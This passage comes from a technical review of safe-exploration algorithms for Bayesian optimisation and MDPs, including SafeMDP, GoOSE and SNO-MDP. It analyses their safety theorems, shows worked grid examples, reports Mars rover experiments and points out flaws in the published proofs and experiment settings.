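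They tested the constant 2 in two simulations. In the first, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 readings from each. On average, the true function left the supposed confidence interval at one or more points for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate varied greatly. They describe taking the readings from [0, 1] but checking the confidence interval over [−2, 2], so many of the failures may have occurred far from any data, where a cautious algorithm wouldn't sample.

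The second simulation addresses this doubt by counting actual violations. It ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function of the same type, with a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. The algorithm tested an unsafe input in 2,862 runs (29%). Since the Lipschitz constant was essentially correct, the narrow intervals are the likely cause. But the simulation used only one function, with a threshold only slightly below its average value, so this rate is not an estimate for other tasks.

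The authors' first remedy is to run SafeOpt with a valid multiplier, which still requires B. Their second, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes B from the safety argument. It assumes a known L and noise that never exceeds a known size E. A reading y in state s' then proves that g(s') ≥ y − E, so

g(s) ≥ y − E − L · d(s, s').

LoSBO uses the GP only to choose promising inputs. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) explains that engineers can tune the GP's multiplier without affecting safety. Fiedler and colleagues report that LoSBO also performed better than existing methods on several classes of synthetic functions.

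LoSBO needs a trustworthy L and a hard limit on the noise, which normally distributed noise doesn't have. The follow-up paper suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. That may be realistic for a controller, but for a rover, L limits how abruptly the ground can steepen, and a cliff edge exceeds almost any useful limit.

Estimating L from data is risky because, as Fiedler and colleagues stress, the readings have to be taken safely. In the running example, the largest change between neighbouring cells from 1 to 5 is 0.6. An agent that used this as L would calculate a lower bound of exactly 0 for cell 6 and enter that cell. Increasing the estimate by a safety factor of 10% would have kept the agent out, but only just, and the true constant is 50% higher than the estimate.

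Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider L about as hard to estimate as the norm, and estimate the norm instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and calculates the norm of each. It discards the 80 or so largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as B, unless a neural network suggests a higher value. *PACSBO*, an earlier version by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), also estimated B from data, but its algorithm had no safety proof.

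The new version has such a proof. With the settings used in the experiments, it guarantees with 99% confidence that a whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. In a test on 200 random functions, the estimate was too low for two. On a function with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt tested unsafe inputs with B = 1, and with B = 25 it was too conservative to find the optimum in the available time. The new algorithm found the optimum without a violation.

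Tokmak and colleagues also applied the method to six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot. They trained a policy in simulation, changed the environment to imitate the real world, and let the algorithm adjust the policy by adding a constant to each action. The algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without violating the threshold, while SafeOpt with a small B violated it frequently. On a real pendulum, the algorithm found a better controller in 30 trials, all of them safe.

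Part of this success comes from using separate norms for small regions around the data. Performance often changes abruptly only where the system becomes unsafe. For example, a system that multiplies its error by 0.9999 at each step settles down, but one that multiplies it by 1.0001 diverges. A single norm for the whole domain must be large enough to cover this jump, so the algorithm is needlessly cautious elsewhere. The local norms are smaller. In the running example, cells 3 to 5 require a norm of 1.7 and cells 5 to 7 require 5.5.

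The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function. Their test on 200 functions barely tests this assumption, because they built those functions in nearly the same way as the random ones. The impossibility argument also applies to B. A function that drops suddenly just beyond the explored region can fit all the readings and have a much larger norm, and only an assumption that such functions are rare or impossible can rule it out.

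## How can an agent map the safe region without crossing the threshold?

An agent can map the safe region by measuring g only in states it has already proved safe, and using each measurement to certify nearby states. SafeMDP, the 2016 algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, does this in rounds. It extends SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm by Yanan Sui and colleagues that can move directly to any machine setting it has certified. In an MDP, the agent must instead travel to a state before measuring there, and must be able to leave afterward. According to *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), SafeOpt is simpler and has stronger guarantees because it has no state transitions.

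### One round of SafeMDP

1. **Update the bounds.** The GP gives every state an interval, its mean plus or minus √β_t standard deviations. The agent intersects this with all earlier intervals for the same state, which leaves a lower bound l_t(s) and an upper bound u_t(s). Seed states start with the interval from h to infinity, and other states start with no bounds.
2. **Classify.** A state s counts as safe if some admitted state s' satisfies l_t(s') − L·d(s, s') ≥ h. Call the set of these states S_t.
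3. **Check the routes.** The agent admits a state from S_t only if it can reach it in one move from the states admitted so far and get back to them through S_t.
4. **Find the expanders.** An admitted state s is an expander if u_t(s) − L·d(s, s') ≥ h for at least one state s' outside S_t. In other words, if g(s) turned out to be as high as it plausibly could be, a reading there would certify something new.
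5. **Travel.** The agent picks the expander with the widest interval and goes there by the shortest safe path, which it finds with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.
6. **Measure** g there and begin the next round.

The agent stops when there are no expanders left, or when the widest interval among them is at most ε.

### Four readings in the running example

Take L = 1, the GP from the previous section and intervals of √2 standard deviations, and suppose that every reading happens to equal the true value. The agent starts with a reading of 1.9 in cell 2. (It begins intersecting intervals only after this reading, because the interval before any data, −1.41 to 1.41, excludes the true value.)

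| Reading | Cell | Bounds on g in that cell | States admitted next | Next cell to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.74 to 2.02 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.46 to 1.74 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.05 to 1.32 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.48 to 0.75 | none | none |

After the first reading, the lower bound of 1.74 in cell 2 guarantees at least 0.74 in cells 1 and 3. Cell 1 isn't an expander, because its upper bound of 2.34 is too low to certify cell 4, three units away. Cell 2 just qualifies, since a value of 2.02 there would certify cell 4 from two units away. The agent goes to cell 3 next because the interval there is almost five times as wide as in cell 2.

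The pit P counts as safe from the first round because its straight-line distance from cell 2 is 1.41 units, and 1.74 − 1.41 = 0.33. At that point the agent can't reach P in one move. Once cell 3 is admitted, P is one move away, but the agent rejects it because its only exit leads to cell 6, which hasn't been certified safe.

The third reading certifies cell 5 with only 0.05 to spare. If noise had lowered that reading by 0.06, the agent would have had to measure cell 4 again. After the fourth reading, g in cell 5 is at most 0.75, which isn't enough to certify cell 6. No expanders remain, so the agent stops with cells 1 to 5, the whole region it could certify with perfect measurements.

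Four readings are enough because the intervals are narrow. With the multiplier of 9.3 from the previous section, the agent would need more than 20 readings in cell 4 before it could enter cell 5.

### The theorem

Suppose that L and the RKHS norm bound are valid, that √β_t follows the formula of Srinivas and colleagues, and that the agent can travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, g(s) ≥ h in every state the agent visits. With the same probability, there is a round t_0 ≤ t* at which the admitted set Ŝ satisfies

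R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Ŝ ⊆ R̄_0(S₀).

The agent has then found everything it could certify at accuracy ε, and nothing beyond what perfect measurements would certify. In the running example with ε = 0.3, the theorem guarantees only cells 1 to 4. The agent also certifies cell 5, because its lower bound in cell 4 is only 0.15 below the true value, while ε allows a gap of 0.3.

The limit t* is the smallest integer for which

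t* / (β_{t*} γ_{t*}) ≥ C · |R̄_0(S₀)| / ε², where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ_n²).

- β is the square of the interval multiplier. A multiplier twice as large requires about four times as many readings.
- γ is the maximum information gain, which is larger for rougher safety functions.
- C depends on the noise. It is 1.7 for a noise level σ_n of 0.1 and 11.5 for a noise level of 1.
- |R̄_0(S₀)| is the number of states in the region. It enters because the proof allows for the worst case, in which the admitted set grows by one state at a time.
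- ε is the accuracy. Halving it raises the right-hand side by a factor of four.

The bound is useless for predicting how many readings the agent will need. For the running example, a world of eight states with ε = 0.3, δ = 0.01, noise of 0.1 and a norm of 5.5, it gives about 19 trillion readings, mostly because of the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm in β_t. The theorem is still useful because it shows that exploration is complete after finitely many readings and how the number depends on the problem.

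The theorem's count also includes only readings, not the moves between them. SafeMDP always goes to the most uncertain expander, however far away it is, and Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to long paths. A conference reviewer of their paper worried that a robot could oscillate between distant ends of the state space.

### Why the guarantee holds

The safety part is an induction. With probability 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true g at all times. Suppose that they do and that every state admitted so far is safe. A new state s enters S_t only if some admitted state z certifies it, and then

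h ≤ l_t(z) − L·d(s, z) ≤ g(z) − L·d(s, z) ≤ g(s).

The middle inequality holds because the interval contains the true value, and the last follows from the Lipschitz constant, so the new state is also safe. The route checks let the agent travel safely between any two admitted states, so it never has to pass through an uncertified state to take a measurement.

The proof of completeness is by contradiction. Suppose the admitted set stops growing while a state s of the certifiable region is still missing. The agent keeps measuring the expander with the widest interval, and because the total information in the readings grows slowly, that width falls to at most ε after enough readings. Since s is certifiable, some admitted state s' satisfies g(s') − ε − L·d(s, s') > h. As long as s has no certificate, s' is an expander, so its interval is at most ε wide and its lower bound is at least g(s') − ε.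 That lower bound is high enough to certify s, which contradicts the assumption. The admitted set therefore keeps growing until it contains the region, and it can grow at most |R̄_0(S₀)| times.

The confidence intervals and the limit on information don't depend on how the agent moves, but two other parts of the method assume known, deterministic transitions. The agent uses the transition function f to work out which states it can reach and return from, and the proof counts the agent as able to return if a fixed sequence of actions leads back. If an action could have more than one outcome, the same sequence might end in an uncertified state. One reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper asked whether this assumption could be relaxed.

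### The Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, using the 1 m cells and height-difference constraint described earlier. The rover starts on fairly level ground. One corner of the area has a hill it can't climb, and another has a crater it can't leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe move.

Of the four methods used for comparison, three are versions of the algorithm with one ingredient missing, and the last moves at random.

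| Method | What is missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | nothing | explores over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Most uncertain safe move | expanders | stays safe but explores only a small part of the area |
| No return condition | the way back | soon gets stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | the limit on g | crosses the crater's edge and then attempts an unsafe move |
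| Random moves | all of these | attempts an unsafe move after some exploration |

The failure of the method without a threshold is the least obvious, because that method does check whether the rover can return. But Mars is flat in the transition model, so the check passes everywhere. The method without a return condition provides an answer to another reviewer's question of why an agent that is always in a safe state needs to be able to return.

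The map has 8,400 cells, so 525 readings are one for every 16 cells. SafeMDP could cover such a large area with so few readings because the GP's length-scale of 14.5 m let each reading inform the estimates for many surrounding cells. Certifying some of the safe moves close to the crater would have required more data.

The experiment shows that each ingredient matters on this terrain. It is weaker evidence that SafeMDP is better than other approaches, because it uses only one map and doesn't test an independent method for safe exploration. Two reviewers criticised the lack of a comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, whose experimental setting the paper adopts. Turchetta and colleagues point out that their cells are 1 m wide, compared with Moldovan and Abbeel's 20 m, and that they didn't have to smooth the terrain data.

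### Where the experiment departs from the theorem

The rover's algorithm differed from the one in the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues used narrow intervals (β_t = 2) and classified moves by the GP's lower bound alone, so they used L only to find expanders.

Dropping the Lipschitz constant L from the classification is the less serious change. If the intervals are valid for all states at once, a state whose lower bound is above h is safe even without L. But completeness no longer follows, because the proof uses L to show that knowing g precisely at one state is enough to certify the next as safe.

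The safety guarantee does not hold with the small β_t. The theorem limits the probability of any failure over the whole run, and Turchetta and colleagues explain that every step beyond the known safe set uses up part of this "probability budget", which makes the agent very cautious. They instead chose the constant to aim for safety at each iteration. SafeMDP made no unsafe move on this map, but it also had a 5° margin in the threshold and parameters tuned for the terrain. Turchetta and colleagues say this tuning was necessary for both safety and satisfactory exploration at this grid resolution. A reviewer asked how anyone would choose those parameters in practice, since the rover is there to find out the heights.

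### Exploring only what the goal requires

SafeMDP treats every expander as worth visiting, even if the states beyond it are of no use. If the row in the running example had twenty more safe cells to the left of cell 1, the agent would map those too, although the best safe reward is in cell 5. SafeOpt and its 2018 successor, StageOpt, have the same weakness. In an example in the GoOSE paper, StageOpt keeps measuring near the threshold even though the best setting is already known to be safe.

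GoOSE avoids this by choosing what to measure based on a goal. Turchetta and colleagues designed it as an add-on to any method that proposes states or settings without regard to safety.

1. The existing method proposes a target from the optimistic safe set, which contains the states that the agent might still be able to certify.
2. If the target is already in the pessimistic safe set, the agent goes there.
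3. If it isn't, the agent ranks the uncertified states by how useful they are for reaching the target, for example by the length of the shortest route through the optimistic set.
4. It takes the highest-ranked state that a single reading could certify, and measures the most uncertain admitted state that could provide the certificate.
5. It repeats this until it has certified the target or the target drops out of the optimistic set. In that case the existing method proposes another.

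In the running example with cell 5 as the goal, GoOSE measures cells 2, 3 and 4 and then stops, because cell 5 is now certified safe. It takes one fewer reading than SafeMDP, and would save many more if the row continued to the left. With cell 7 as the goal and ε = 0.2, GoOSE also has to measure cell 5, and that reading rules out cell 6, the only way to cell 7.

GoOSE also expands the admitted set more quickly. In a chain of m states where the lower bound of each state guarantees the safety of the next, SafeMDP admits one state per round and takes m − 1 rounds, while GoOSE repeats the expansion within a round until the set stops changing. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), which compares GoOSE with SafeOpt for optimisation without state transitions, describes the two methods' safe sets as expanding identically. In that setting, GoOSE's advantage comes from its choice of where to measure.

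GoOSE's guarantee has the same form as SafeMDP's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent visits no unsafe state, and the same kind of limit t* applies whatever ranking it uses. If all states have equal rank, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does, so its worst case is no better. But GoOSE's theorem uses a newer interval multiplier, which reduces the limit for the running example from 19 trillion readings to about 360,000.

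Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP and with SEO, an earlier algorithm that seeks a good policy for a given cost but isn't guaranteed to find a safe path to the goal when one exists. In 800 artificial grid worlds, SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. They also tested the algorithms on maps of 16 locations on Mars, with four pairs of start and goal on each map. Each map had 100 to 150 cells of 10 m on each side. The table gives the averages relative to SafeMDP.

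| Quantity | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

These figures support the reviewer's concern about long journeys. SafeMDP's exploration routes were about eight times as long as GoOSE's and 140 times as long as SEO's. SEO minimises travel directly, but it has to solve two MDPs at each iteration, which explains its computing time. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could travel less if its ranking also accounted for distance from the agent's current position.

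The experiments left the return condition almost untested. In both the artificial worlds and the Mars maps, the safety of a move doesn't depend on its direction, so the agent can safely undo any safe move. On Mars, this means that the rover may not drive down a slope that it couldn't climb, and the crater that trapped the earlier rover is simply off limits. (The constraint as printed would allow every slope, since it requires an absolute value to be above a negative number. The intended limit is evidently 25° in either direction.)

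In a separate test on optimisation without state transitions, GoOSE approached the best safe value of randomly generated functions faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The test's design favoured GoOSE because the function to maximise was also the safety function, so the best point had the largest safety margin. Measurements near the threshold would be less wasteful in a task where the best setting lies close to it, as a machine's fastest safe speed often does.

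GoOSE's experiments still departed from the theory by using a constant β_t of 3 and no Lipschitz constant. Turchetta and colleagues say that this value of β_t ensures safety in practice, but their Mars results don't include a count of violations. They also attribute the value to the SafeMDP paper, which used 2. They set the GP's parameters for each map by fitting it to 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations. On a real mission, these measurements could come from satellite images.

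### Continuous systems

SafeMDP and GoOSE operate on a finite set of states. A robot arm or a drone has continuous positions and speeds, and a fine grid over these soon becomes too large. The machine also can't follow a planned path exactly while the agent is still learning how it responds.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) addresses the second difficulty for nonlinear systems with uncertain dynamics. The agent starts in a known safe set and only follows policies that are safe under every dynamics model consistent with its data. It collects data where these policies pass through regions of high uncertainty. Each measurement rules out some models, which enlarges the set of policies the agent can prove safe. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent stays safe throughout and explores the dynamics to a chosen tolerance. The paper identifies steering an unknown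 system to each measurement as a key challenge, and its bound on total exploration time includes this travel, which SafeMDP's theorem leaves out.

Shinde and colleagues keep SafeMDP's expanding safe sets but allow random transitions. For continuous states, they replace the list of safe states with an indicator function, which returns 1 for states in the safe set and 0 for all others. The agent can then check individual states without storing the whole set. They compute the indicator from the Gaussian process (GP) mean estimate, whereas SafeMDP uses a lower confidence bound. They warn that a relaxed version of their method needs carefully chosen GP parameters, so that distant unexplored states count as unsafe while readings at the boundary still reduce uncertainty enough for the set to grow.

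## How can an agent also earn close to the best safe reward?

SafeMDP maps the safe region but ignores reward, and GoOSE needs another method to propose its targets. An agent that initially knows neither r nor g has to learn both and collect reward without leaving the states it can prove safe. A step that helps with one of these tasks often doesn't help with the others.

### Mixing an optimistic and a pessimistic plan

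Wachi, Sui and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (2018), pursue reward and safety at the same time. Their algorithm, SafeExpOpt-MDP, sorts the states into safe, unsafe and uncertain ones and then solves two MDPs. The optimistic MDP treats every uncertain state as safe, and the pessimistic MDP treats every uncertain state as unsafe. If Ĵ(s) and J̄(s) are the values of state s in the two MDPs, the agent moves to the certified neighbour with the highest

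η Ĵ(s) + (1 − η) J̄(s) = J̄(s) + η ( Ĵ(s) − J̄(s) ),

where the designer sets η between 0 and 1. The difference Ĵ − J̄ is the extra value that the agent could obtain if the uncertain states turned out to be safe. The agent therefore explores safety mainly where it could open the way to reward. Both values also include a bonus for states whose reward the agent doesn't know well.

An agent using this method can settle for a mediocre reward. Suppose that cell 1 in the running example gives a reward of 3.5 per step instead of 1, that the agent has certified cells 1 to 4, and that cell 5 is the only uncertain state. The table lists the values for an agent in cell 2 that knows the rewards and uses η = 0.5.

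| Next cell | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| 2 | 39.2 | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| 3 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 36.3 |

The agent moves to cell 1 and stays there, since staying has a higher average than going back to cell 2. Readings in cell 1 give little information about cell 5, so the averages don't change. From cell 2, this behaviour has a value of 32.5, compared with 39.2 for walking to cell 5. The agent would have gone towards cell 5 if η had been above 0.57, but a designer who doesn't know the rewards can't work out that number beforehand.

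The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out. It shows that the mixed value the agent computes approaches the same mixture of the true optimistic and pessimistic optima. In the example, the agent's mixed values are already exact, but the agent still ends up in the wrong cell.

Wachi and colleagues compared SafeExpOpt-MDP with SafeMDP and with Moldovan and Abbeel's method on 100 random 30-by-30 grids. SafeExpOpt-MDP earned 0.774 of the reward that an agent with full knowledge would earn, Moldovan and Abbeel's method earned 0.740, and SafeMDP earned 0.701. SafeExpOpt-MDP's lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is small compared with the spread between grids, which was about 0.2 for each algorithm.

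On a 40 by 30 metre area of Mars with a reward only in one rectangular region, the three scores were 36, 29 and 5. On a much larger map of Holden Crater, they were 67, 45 and 0, while an agent that knew both g and r scored 458. An agent that knew g but not r scored only 78, so most of the shortfall came from not knowing where the reward was. Until the rover found the rewarding region, it had no reason to prefer any direction, so it moved at random.

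### Safety first, then reward

Wachi and Sui separated the two tasks in their 2020 algorithm, SNO-MDP (short for "safe near-optimal MDP"). In the first stage, the agent explores as in SafeMDP, to an accuracy of ε_g. Let X⁻ be the certified set at the end of this stage. In the second stage, the agent plans with

J(s) = max over s' of [ U(s') + γ J(s') ], with U(s') = μ_r(s') + √α · σ_r(s'),

where s' ranges over the states in X⁻ that the agent can enter from s in one move. U is the upper confidence bound on the reward. The agent holds its estimates fixed while it solves this equation, so it can use value iteration as in any ordinary MDP. After each move it updates the reward estimates and solves the equation again.

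Separating the stages leaves the agent with only the standard problem of balancing known reward against reward it might discover. This also avoids the trap in the example above, because the agent certifies cell 5 before comparing any rewards.

In the first stage of the original running example, the agent moves through cells 2 to 5 and certifies cell 1 without visiting it. It begins the second stage in cell 5, where it has seen a reward of 5. Cell 1 is four moves away, so going there is worthwhile only if its reward is above about 6.5 per step. If the upper bound U for cell 1 is above that value, the agent goes there, finds a reward of 1 and returns to cell 5. Otherwise, it stays in cell 5.

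### Stopping the safety stage early

To keep the first stage from wasting time on low-reward states, Wachi and Sui added a test called ES², for "Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety". After each round, the agent solves an auxiliary MDP on the optimistic safe set X⁺. The rewards in this MDP favour leaving the certified set:

- a certified state has its lowest plausible reward, μ_r − √α · σ_r, and
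- an uncertified state has its highest plausible reward, μ_r + √α · σ_r.

If the best plan still stays inside X⁻ from every certified state, the agent stops exploring safety. As long as the bounds hold, the true rewards are at least as high inside X⁻ and at most as high outside it as this MDP assumes, so if staying inside is best in this MDP, it is also best in reality.

Suppose the agent has certified cells 1 to 4, knows that each gives a reward of at least 1 per step, and is unsure only about cell 5. Staying in cell 4 has a value of at least 10. If cell 5 could give a reward of 5 per step, moving there could have a value of 50, so the agent keeps exploring. If cell 5 could give at most 0.8 per step, its value is at most 8, so the agent stops exploring.

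Checking every certified state makes the test stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the agent has certified cells 1 to 5 and knows their rewards, and one uncertified cell lies to the left of cell 1. From cell 1, the plan would enter the uncertified cell if its reward could exceed 3.9 per step, so exploration would continue. But an agent already in cell 5 would gain from going there only if the reward exceeded 7.1.

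With the published algorithm, the agent can stop too soon or overlook a good state, because the formula for X⁺ adds only states one move away in each round and the paper doesn't specify the initial set. If X⁺ starts from the seed, then after the first reading in the running example it contains only cells 1 to 3. These are all already certified, so the test passes and the agent never discovers cell 5. The agent can avoid this by expanding X⁺ until it stops growing and only then applying the test.

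The second problem arises after the test passes, because Wachi and Sui restrict the reward stage to Y, the set of states that the auxiliary plan enters from X⁻. Suppose cells 1 to 4 are certified, no other state could be safe, and the agent knows that cells 2 to 4 each give a reward of 1. It hasn't visited cell 1, whose reward could be anything from 0.1 to 9. The auxiliary MDP assigns cell 1 a reward of 0.1, so the plan leaves cell 1 if it starts there and otherwise stays in cells 2 to 4. Y therefore excludes cell 1, and the agent never finds out whether the reward there is 9. Planning over all of X⁻ in the reward stage would solve this without affecting the argument for stopping.

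### Weighting states by their probability of being safe

ES² gives full weight to every state that might be safe, however unlikely that is, so it often stops late. Wachi and Sui's practical version, P-ES², uses the probability p(s') that g(s') ≥ h under the GP. Its auxiliary value is

V(s) = max over s' of p(s') · [ r'(s') + γ V(s') ],

where r' is the reward used in ES². This amounts to assuming that each move into s' fails with probability 1 − p(s') and leaves the agent in a dead end with no reward. In exchange for stopping sooner, P-ES² gives up the guarantee of near-optimal reward. Neither test affects safety, since the agent stays in certified states either way.

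P-ES² discounts uncertain states too heavily because it applies the probability that a cell is safe at every step the agent would spend there, even though the cell is either safe or not. In the running example, suppose cell 5 gives a reward of 5 and is safe with probability p, while the certified cells give a reward of 1. If the risk is counted once, cell 5 has an expected value of 50p, which exceeds the 10 available elsewhere when p is above 0.2. Under P-ES², p has to be above 0.71. An agent that considered cell 5 70% likely to be safe would therefore stop exploring and accept a value of 10.

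### What the three theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 extends SafeMDP's guarantee to both stages of SNO-MDP, with a failure probability of at most δ_g. Its bound t* on the length of the safety stage is measured in moves, whereas SafeMDP's bound is measured in readings. t* therefore includes an extra factor D, the diameter of the MDP, which is the number of moves between the two states furthest apart. The diameter in the running example is 6, although the agent never has to travel more than 4 moves between certified cells. If the pit had no exit, D would be infinite and the bound would be useless, even though the agent never enters the pit. A diameter measured within the safe region would be more appropriate.

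Theorem 2 concerns reward. For all but t* steps, the value of the agent's policy is within ε_V of the optimum, where

ε_V = V_max · ( δ_g + Σ / R_max ) and Σ = ½ √( C_r α Γ / t* ).

R_max is the highest possible reward, and V_max = R_max / (1 − γ) is the highest possible value. Γ is the maximum information gain for the reward, and C_r depends on the noise. In the running example, R_max is 9 and V_max is 90. With δ_g = 0.01, the gap is 0.9 + 10Σ.

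In this theorem, the length of the safety stage determines the gap, whereas in most results of this type the user chooses the gap and the theorem gives the number of steps required. If g is easy to learn, t* is small and the guaranteed gap is large. To halve Σ, the agent has to explore for about four times as long, and the user can make it do so only by demanding a safety accuracy that the task may not need. The theorem also defines the optimum over the certifiable region only.

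The proof also has a gap. It requires the reward uncertainty to be below Σ in every certified state after t* steps, and cites a lemma by Chowdhury and Gopalan for this. That lemma bounds the sum of the uncertainties at the points the algorithm has selected. This can make the average uncertainty over visited states small, but the uncertainty may still be large in a state the agent has never visited. If the reward has the same kernel as the safety function in the earlier GP example, even unlimited readings in cells 2 to 5 leave a standard deviation of 0.17 in cell 1, while Σ tends to zero as t* grows. The agent may therefore still make detours after t* to states whose reward it overestimates, and the theorem doesn't count these. Each visit corrects an overestimate, so it should be possible to prove a version of the theorem that allows for additional steps in the second stage.

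Theorem 3 gives the same kind of guarantee for SNO-MDP with ES², with the stopping time t̃ in place of t*. Wachi and Sui describe this as maintaining near-optimality, but Σ shrinks with time, so stopping earlier makes the guaranteed gap larger. Stopping after a quarter of the steps roughly doubles Σ. The proof also assumes that the best next state always lies in Y. This is false in the example where Y leaves out cell 1, so Theorem 3 doesn't hold for the algorithm as published.

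The theorems also depend on known, deterministic transitions, because the planning equations have the agent choose its next state directly.

Murali and colleagues' 2026 algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps the two stages but ends the first when the greatest uncertainty in the certified set falls below a bound that the user sets. The user can thus control the accuracy directly, and a certified state such as cell 1 can't remain poorly known when the second stage begins.

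### SNO-MDP's experiments

Wachi and Sui built GP-Safety-Gym, an open-source environment that displays reward as colour and safety as height, for synthetic tests. They generated random reward and safety functions on a 20 by 20 grid and let the agent observe both functions in its own cell and neighbouring cells. After switching to the second stage, SNO-MDP reached the same average reward as an agent with full knowledge. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck in a local optimum when it hadn't expanded the safe region far enough. P-ES² reached high rewards sooner than ES².

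The Mars experiment used the same 40 by 30 metre area as the 2018 paper, with 1,200 cells and a randomly generated smooth reward. The table gives the reward over the whole episode relative to that of an agent with full knowledge.

| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows r and g | 1.00 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 |
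| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |

Without early stopping, SNO-MDP earned less than the older SafeExpOpt-MDP, probably because it spent much of the episode exploring safety. It therefore beat the older method only when it stopped exploring early, and this highest-scoring version has no optimality guarantee. The ranking could also change with the length of the episode, since a longer episode leaves more time to make up the reward lost in the first stage. The paper doesn't report the spread of these scores, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.78 may be due to chance.

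Wachi and Sui fixed β at 2 and α at 3 in both experiments instead of using the values from their theorems, so the absence of unsafe actions doesn't test Theorem 1. SafeMDP and SafeExpOpt-MDP took no unsafe actions either, so the experiments compare the methods only on reward.

Wachi and Sui's description of the Mars constraint is inconsistent. They define g as the slope angle and set the threshold at h = −tan 25°, or −0.466. A slope angle is never negative, so every cell would satisfy g ≥ h, however steep. The threshold makes sense if g is the negative tangent of the slope, which is how Murali and colleagues write it. Any cell steeper than 25° would then be unsafe, as Wachi and Sui state. The 2018 paper instead combines the same threshold with the height difference from the SafeMDP experiment. If the 2020 experiment reused that definition, the rover could drive down steep slopes.

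### Using sensors instead of assuming smoothness

The algorithms described so far infer the safety of a new state from its distance to known ones, which fails where safety changes abruptly. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) introduces SPO-LF, an algorithm that instead uses what the agent's sensors detect from afar. Each state s has a feature vector φ(s), such as a set of distance readings, which the agent receives for all states within sensor range. The agent measures the reward r and the safety g only in the state it occupies. SPO-LF learns from these measurements how the features relate to reward and safety, then predicts both for the other states within sensor range.

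The paper makes four assumptions:

- Reward and safety follow generalised linear models, r(s) = μ_r(φ(s)ᵀθ_r) and g(s) = μ_g(φ(s)ᵀθ_g), with unknown weights θ and known, strictly increasing link functions μ.
- The link functions are smooth and have a slope bounded away from zero.
- The agent starts in a safe seed.
- The measurement noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution.

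This approach uses no Lipschitz constant or kernel. In the running example, an agent in cell 4 that can see the features of cell 5 can certify cell 5 as safe if its estimate of g there is accurate to within 0.6, however quickly g changes between cells. With estimates accurate to within 0.3, the agent can therefore certify cells 1 to 5, whereas the Lipschitz step reached only cell 4. The larger region also raises the value of the theorem's comparison policy from 10 to 39.2.

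The confidence interval for g in a visible state is

μ_g( φᵀθ̂_g ) ± β · √( φᵀ W⁻¹ φ ),

where θ̂_g is the estimated weight vector and W is the sum of φφᵀ over all readings. The square root is small when the agent has already taken readings in states with similar features. The same square root appears in the interval for the reward, so a reading that is informative about one function is informative about the other. This allows Wachi and colleagues to drop the separate safety stage. The agent makes an optimistic plan over all states that might be safe, but it moves only into certified ones.

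On its own, this rule often left the agent stuck. If its preferred next state isn't certified, the best permitted action may be to wait and plan to enter on the next step, but the same calculation then gives the same result. Wachi and colleagues therefore added "event-triggered safe expansion". When the preferred state isn't certified, the agent travels to the certified state with the greatest uncertainty, takes a reading there, and then returns to pursuing reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also replaces the usual sequence of expanding first and optimising afterwards. Its algorithm, SOOPER, uses a single objective that includes bonuses for exploration and for expanding the safe set.

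SPO-LF's theorems are weaker than SNO-MDP's in some respects. The first theorem is meant to guarantee safety at all steps with probability at least 1 − δ_g, but its multiplier β is a constant taken from a bound for a single time step. The chance of an error accumulates over time, so the proof would need a confidence interval that widens with the number of steps. SPO-LF also doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the whole safe region, because the agent explores safety only when the reward justifies it.

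The second theorem bounds the loss of value by

V_max · δ_g + β_r √( 2Hd ln( (t + H)/d ) )

for all but T* steps, where H is the planning horizon and d the number of features. Per step, this loss shrinks as the horizon gets longer, but it doesn't shrink as the agent learns; it even grows slowly with t. T* also includes the number of states in the safe region. The paper's main experiment used a grid of 625 cells and runs of 400 iterations, so if most cells were safe, the runs ended before the guarantee began.

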